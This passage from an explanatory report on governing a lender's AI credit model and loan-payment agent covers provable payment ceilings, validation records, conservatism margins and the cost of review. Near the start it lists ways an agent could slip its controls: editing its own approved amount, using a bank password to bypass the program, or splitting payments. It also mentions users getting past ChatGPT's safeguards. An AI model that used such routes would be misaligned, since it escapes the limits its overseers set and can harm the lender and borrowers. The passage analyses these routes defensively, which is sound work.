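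The program is short enough that a person can read it and a solver can prove that no request can break these conditions. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it holds whatever the agent reads or writes, and it still holds after any update to the model by the vendor.

The system around the program must also be designed correctly. An agent that can edit the approved amount in the loan record can raise its own ceiling. If it has a password for the bank's ordinary payment screen, it can bypass the program. When two requests arrive at the same moment, the program could check both against a total of $2.9 million and approve another $100,000 for each, unless it checks and updates the total in a single operation. If the program limits each payment but not the daily total, the agent can split a large sum into many small payments. The validator can check for all of these problems with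 the usual methods for reviewing software.

A ceiling limits the harm from a failure but doesn't make the agent's decisions correct. A $5,000 payment can satisfy every condition even if the lender approved the loan because of a misread payslip. The two kinds of guarantee therefore work best together. If tests show that at most one payment in 1,000 is wrong and no loan exceeds $30,000, the lender can expect to misdirect or wrongly lend at most $1.8 million on 60,000 loans. If an attacker causes failures so that the tested rate no longer applies, the daily ceiling still limits the loss to $3 million a day until somebody notices.

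Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, offers a way to organise such limits. It is a framework for cybersecurity teams that grants an agent authority for one kind of action at a time and enforces the decisions through the team's tools. Each workflow gets a row in a table with its level of autonomy, the person who answers for it and the date when the permission expires. Zeltser's idea is to widen the agent's autonomy as it earns trust. The lender could also make a permission expire whenever the vendor changes the model. Its table might include these limits:

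| Action | Limit in ordinary software | What the validator still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Read documents | Access only to the current applicant's files | Whether the agent records the right income |
| Change a record | Staff can reverse every change | Whether the changes are correct |
| Pay out a loan | Approved amount, verified account, daily total | Whether the lender should have approved the loan |
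| Send a refusal | Only reasons from an approved list | Whether the reason is the true one |

The last row shows a way to avoid some of the difficulty of open-ended text. The agent picks reasons from a list of 30 instead of writing the letter freely, and ordinary software inserts a lawyer-approved sentence for each. The agent can no longer invent a reason, and the validator can count how many of its choices are right or wrong. The lender could also take the reasons directly from the boosted model. It would then hardly need a language model for refusals, and could keep the agent for reading documents, where people can check its answers.

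## Deciding on a model when the guarantees are incomplete

The lender's committee now has to decide whether to approve the boosted model. The validator has limits on its errors, a proof of one behaviour and a fairness test, but each depends on an assumption, and one important question has no answer yet. The committee can put all of this on one page. It agreed the limits in the second column before development began:

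| Claim | Agreed limit | Evidence | Assumption | Who checks it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on approved loans | Below 4% | At most 3.8%, from 10,000 held-out loans | New borrowers resemble these | Monitoring team | Return to the old model |
| Default rate in the low-risk band | At most 2% | At most 1.7%, from 1,000 loans | Borrowers default independently | Credit economist | Officers check these loans too |
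| Ranks borrowers better than the old model | Higher AUC | 78 against 74 on the same loans | No input dates from after the loan | Database owner | Remove the input and retest |
| Higher income never raises predicted risk | No exceptions | Solver's proof | The solver's copy matches the live model | Validator | Fix the copy and repeat the proof |
| Smaller group's approval rate, relative to the larger group's | At least 80% | Unclear: 83%, interval 72% to 96% | Applicants' groups are recorded correctly | Fair-lending team | Correct the records and retest |
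| Default rate of applicants the old model rejects | At most 10% | None | None yet | Nobody yet | Keep rejecting them |

The ECB similarly expects banks that calculate capital with their own models to keep a register that lists each model's owner, its key weaknesses and any restrictions on its use.

Each assumption needs a named person to check it. Otherwise the developers may think the validator has checked for leaks of future data, while the validator thinks the database team has.

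The economist could overturn the claim about the low-risk band before launch. An asset correlation of only 4% would raise the limit from 1.7% to 3.0%, above the agreed 2%. The committee should then treat the claim as unproven, even though the validator applied the formula correctly.

The committee also has to consider the claims together. Five of the six depend on a sample. If each eventually has a limit with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is false could be as high as 25%. Using 99% confidence for each would reduce that maximum to 5%, but it would also raise the limit on the error rate from 3.8% to 3.95% and the limit for the low-risk band from 1.7% to about 2.0%, leaving no margin on either.

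### Agreeing the limits first

Under the 2026 US guidance, effective development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose. Sudjianto and Zhang add a method for turning that purpose into tests. The firm asks what could go wrong, finds a measure for each problem and sets a threshold of acceptable risk.

If the lender does this before anyone builds the model, the review has an end point. A committee member can still ask for another test, but must add a row to the record and explain which harm the existing rows do not cover. New facts, such as a fault in the data, should reopen the review.

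EU regulators are doing something similar for changes to banks' capital models. In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the EU's technical banking standards, issued new draft rules on which changes count as material. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA streamlines supervisory approvals for IRB model changes* (2026) says that the rules draw on ten years of supervisory experience and need the European Commission's endorsement. Esposito (2026) writes in *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* that they rely more on numerical thresholds because many qualitative criteria had led to a large number of cases.

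The committee has to write down the exact formula for the measure as well as the alarm threshold. Sudjianto and Zhang treat the population stability index as another name for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but they differ. When the lender's share of self-employed applicants doubles from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.196 and the divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.024. If a team agreed on an alarm at 0.1 for the index but installed software that computes the divergence, this change would not trigger the alarm.

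People can also change a measure so that a model or a portfolio passes. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase was losing money on a portfolio of credit derivatives, and its value-at-risk model set off warnings. The bank adopted a new model that calculated a lower risk. Demos, a US advocacy group, argues that the bank did this to turn off the warnings, and that it skipped the usual months of running the two models side by side. The traders then added to their bets. The bank lost more than $6.2 billion, and a news report republished in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) says the new formula understated the risks and fuelled the loss. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) treats the affair as a case history of derivatives risks and abuses.

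A new measure can be better than the old one. The lender could require someone outside the business line to approve any change of measure, and could report both figures for several months.

Even a valid limit on a model's error rate can fail to limit the harm from its errors. Suppose two versions of the lender's model differ only in which 100 defaulters they fail to flag. One misses people with $5,000 loans, and the other misses people with $30,000 loans. Their error rates are the same, but the lender could lose up to $500,000 with the first and up to $3 million with the second. The committee could add a limit on expected losses in dollars.

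### When a row stays empty

The lender has several choices besides waiting for the last two rows of the record to be settled. The Federal Reserve guidance allows it to use the model before validation is complete in urgent cases, but it should then tell the people who rely on the model about the model's limitations. The guidance doesn't define "urgent", so the committee should record why it couldn't wait.

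For the rejected applicants, the best option is to limit the model's use. The lender could use the new model only for people whom the old one would also accept, and make small loans to 500 randomly chosen people from the rest. The lender would turn away some good customers for at least a year, but it wouldn't lend to thousands of people about whom it has no evidence.

The lender could also run the new model alongside the old one, scoring every application with both but using only the old model's scores to make decisions. Within a month it would know how often the models disagree and whether the software works. It still wouldn't learn whether the new model is right about applicants whom only that model would accept, because they wouldn't get loans.

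Running two models is expensive, and supervisors sometimes make banks do it for a long time. Until recently, euro-area banks needed the ECB's approval before they could use a materially changed capital model. The ECB generally counts a first switch from a traditional method to machine learning as a material change. In March 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would assess changes to credit-risk models after banks start using them, subject to safeguards. Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes* reports that from 1 October banks could start using a material change shortly after applying, and that fewer changes would lead to an on-site review. This shortens the wait for the supervisor, but the bank still has to validate the model itself.

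Human review of applications near the cut-off can help only if the officers improve on the model. The ECB expects banks to measure how human judgement affects a model's ability to separate risky borrowers from safe ones. If the lender's AUC is 78 before officers change ratings and 76 afterwards, their changes are making the ranking worse.

The committee could instead approve the model for a short period, after which it would automatically go out of use if nobody acted. But the period has to be long enough to produce evidence. A six-month approval would expire before the lender had any 12-month outcomes. After 18 months, the lender would have complete outcomes for the loans from the first six months. A shorter approval makes sense only if the committee is willing to judge the model on early missed payments.

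The committee should reject the new model if no restriction would contain the harm, or if it is no better than the old one. Before rejecting it, the committee should fill in the same record for the old model. The old model, a logistic regression, has no outcomes for rejected applicants either, though this matters less because those applicants don't get loans under it. But if nobody has tested the old model's approval rates by group, an unclear result for the new model is a poor reason to keep the old one.

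### Adding a margin of conservatism

If a risk estimate might be too low, a bank can add a *margin of conservatism* to it. EU law requires this of banks that calculate capital with their own models. The lender could use the same method to set its prices and reserves.

EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* explain the steps. The bank first corrects known biases, which may raise or lower the figure, to get its best estimate. It then adds three margins:

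> final estimate = best estimate + A + B + C.

A covers faults in the data or the method, such as missing default dates. B covers changes in lending standards, the market or the law. C covers ordinary estimation error and must be greater than zero.

For the probability of default, the ECB expects C to reflect the uncertainty in the average of the yearly default rates. C should be larger if a bank has fewer observations or a shorter history. Suppose the lender finds records for five years, with default rates of 3.2%, 3.6%, 4.0%, 4.4% and 4.8%. The average is 4.0%, with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. If the years are independent and roughly normally distributed, a one-sided 95% margin is 0.60 points. With 20 years of data and the same spread, the margin would be 0.24 points. The ECB warns that default rates may be related over time, especially if a bank calculates them over overlapping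 periods, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

Suppose the lender also adds 0.2 percentage points for missing default dates and 0.5 because it has recently relaxed its lending standards. The final estimate is 4.0% + 0.2% + 0.5% + 0.6% = 5.3%. The lender should record that the 0.5 is mostly judgement, while the 0.6 comes from data.

Adding a margin of 1.3 points to every applicant's predicted risk can't fix a bad ranking, because the applicants stay in the same order. If the lender also refuses anyone whose adjusted risk is above 10%, it rejects applicants with a best estimate between 8.7% and 10%, whether or not the model was wrong about them. The lender may prefer to use the margin to set its reserves but not to decide which loans to approve.

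Under the EBA guidelines, a bank that adds a margin should still make a plan to correct the fault within a reasonable time. Once it has corrected the fault, it may reduce and eventually remove margins A and B. Banks should also check that very large adjustments aren't distorting the estimates. If the lender needed a margin of four percentage points on an estimate of 4%, it would probably be better off rebuilding the model.

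Banks calculate these margins in very different ways. In a discussion paper on simplifying the rules, the EBA (2026) says that the methods for C vary so much that results are hard to compare, and that they can be overly conservative for portfolios with few defaults. It is considering a more standard method for C and an optional simpler one for A and B. It also warns that the harm excessive capital does to lending can outweigh the benefit of extra stability. In its *EBF Response to the EBA Discussion Paper* (2026), the European Banking Federation similarly says that simpler rules shouldn't introduce "unintended conservatism", though its members would benefit from lower capital requirements.

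### The case for provable limits

Some researchers would consider the lender's record too weak for a system that could do serious harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that an AI system is safe, and that experimental tests alone can't give enough confidence. They are writing about very capable AI and safety-critical systems, which they compare with aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they don't discuss credit models.

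Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on conditions staying similar. A self-driving car might complete a million miles safely, then have more accidents once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A lender has the same problem when brokers learn how to improve their clients' scores.

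They give the historical example of bridges, about 25% of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory can be worth waiting for, but it transfers imperfectly to lending, because borrowers and brokers react to a credit model, while gravity is unaffected by a new bridge.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a guarantee should have three parts: a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. For the lender, the specification could be that at most 5% of borrowers default. The description of the world would have to cover jobs, incomes, interest rates and how borrowers react to them. A proof would be no more reliable than this description.

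The approach is much more practical for the lender's small payment program, where a few conditions define the acceptable payments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system.

Dalrymple and colleagues' disagreement with banks' usual practice is also narrower than it sounds. They would accept a sound upper limit on the probability of failure instead of a strict proof, and they say that a safety case can use empirical arguments. A test-set bound is a modest step in that direction, though they would object to its assumption that future applicants resemble past ones.

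### The case for broad testing

Sudjianto and Zhang draw on more than a decade of managing model risk in banks to offer a detailed programme that relies mainly on tests. For the lender, the programme would start during development, with checks of the data, retraining with different random seeds, and comparisons with simpler and more complex models.

The validator then splits the results into segments to look for weaknesses. A model may work well for people with middle incomes but badly for those with very high or low ones, or it may fail only at certain debt ratios. Segmenting is a good way to find problems that an average hides, but it also produces false alarms. If the validator tests 100 segments at the 5% level, about five will look bad by chance even if the model works equally well in all of them. A second sample can show which problems are real.

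The validator next assesses reliability by checking calibration and using conformal prediction to measure uncertainty. To assess robustness, they change inputs slightly, perhaps moving every income by 1%, and see how much the predictions change. To assess resilience, they test the model on different periods and under simulated downturns.

The programme continues after launch. If the model's performance declines, the validator can look for the cause by matching each new loan with similar loans in the old test data and comparing the prediction errors. Suppose the model predicts that 8% of a group of new self-employed borrowers will default and 10% do, while 8% of similar borrowers in the old data defaulted, as predicted. The relation between traits and default has probably changed. If the errors are the same for both groups, a change in the mix of applicants is more likely to explain the decline.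 The comparison works only if the recorded traits include everything important that changed about the applicants.

This would find many faults that a single error limit misses. But Sudjianto and Zhang don't say what the thresholds should be or compare the later losses of banks that follow the programme with those of banks that don't. They also leave fairness, safety and security to a separate paper.

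Supporters of testing can also argue that a demand for proof may keep a worse model in use, though Sudjianto and Zhang don't make this argument. The old logistic regression has no proven limit on its future errors in a recession either. If the committee won't replace it until a new model has such a limit, borrowers and the lender bear the old model's mistakes in the meantime.

A proof is more valuable than broad testing when an attacker can choose the inputs or one failure could be disastrous, provided that someone can write down exactly what must never happen. The lender's default model makes many small mistakes, so for its error rate, broad testing, a cap on the size of each loan and good monitoring are probably enough. The payment program should have a proof, because a short one is available and a failure could empty an account.

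### What a wrong decision would cost

The committee can estimate what it would lose by approving a bad model and by delaying a good one. Suppose the lender makes 5,000 loans a month and loses $5,000 on each default. With the old model, 4% of loans default. A good new model would reduce this to 3.5%, and a bad one would raise it to 5%.

If the committee spends another six months reviewing a good model, the lender makes 30,000 loans with the old one. That means 150 avoidable defaults and a loss of $750,000.

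If the lender approves a bad model, it won't have the first 12-month outcomes for a year, and the betting test then needs about 2,500 loans on average to raise an alarm. The alarm would therefore come after roughly 13 months. By then the lender would have made 65,000 loans, with 650 extra defaults and a loss of $3.25 million.

The bad approval costs more, but it may also be less likely. Let p be the probability that the model is bad, d the chance that six more months of review would reveal it, B the cost of approving a bad model and G the cost of delaying a good one. More review is worthwhile if

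> p · d · B > (1 − p) · G.

If the review would certainly find the problem, the committee should wait when p is above about 19%. If it would find the problem only half the time, the threshold rises to about 32%. A review that involves more documents without making a bad model easier to detect has a low d, so it is hard to justify even if it is short.

Better monitoring also weakens the case for waiting. If early missed payments rise along with defaults, the lender could detect the bad model after about four months. It would have made 20,000 loans by then, so the loss would be $1 million. Even a perfect six-month review would then be worthwhile only if p were above 43%.

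These figures leave out some harm. Each extra default also damages a borrower's credit record, and a model that refuses good applicants harms people who never appear in the lender's losses. The committee can include these harms in B and G, or set a separate limit on any harm it doesn't want to trade against money.

The hardest number to find is p. The lender could estimate it by counting how many of its past new models did worse than the ones they replaced. If three of the last 20 did, the estimate is 15%, which is below the 19% threshold and favours approval. But the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%, so 20 models are too few to establish whether p is below the threshold.
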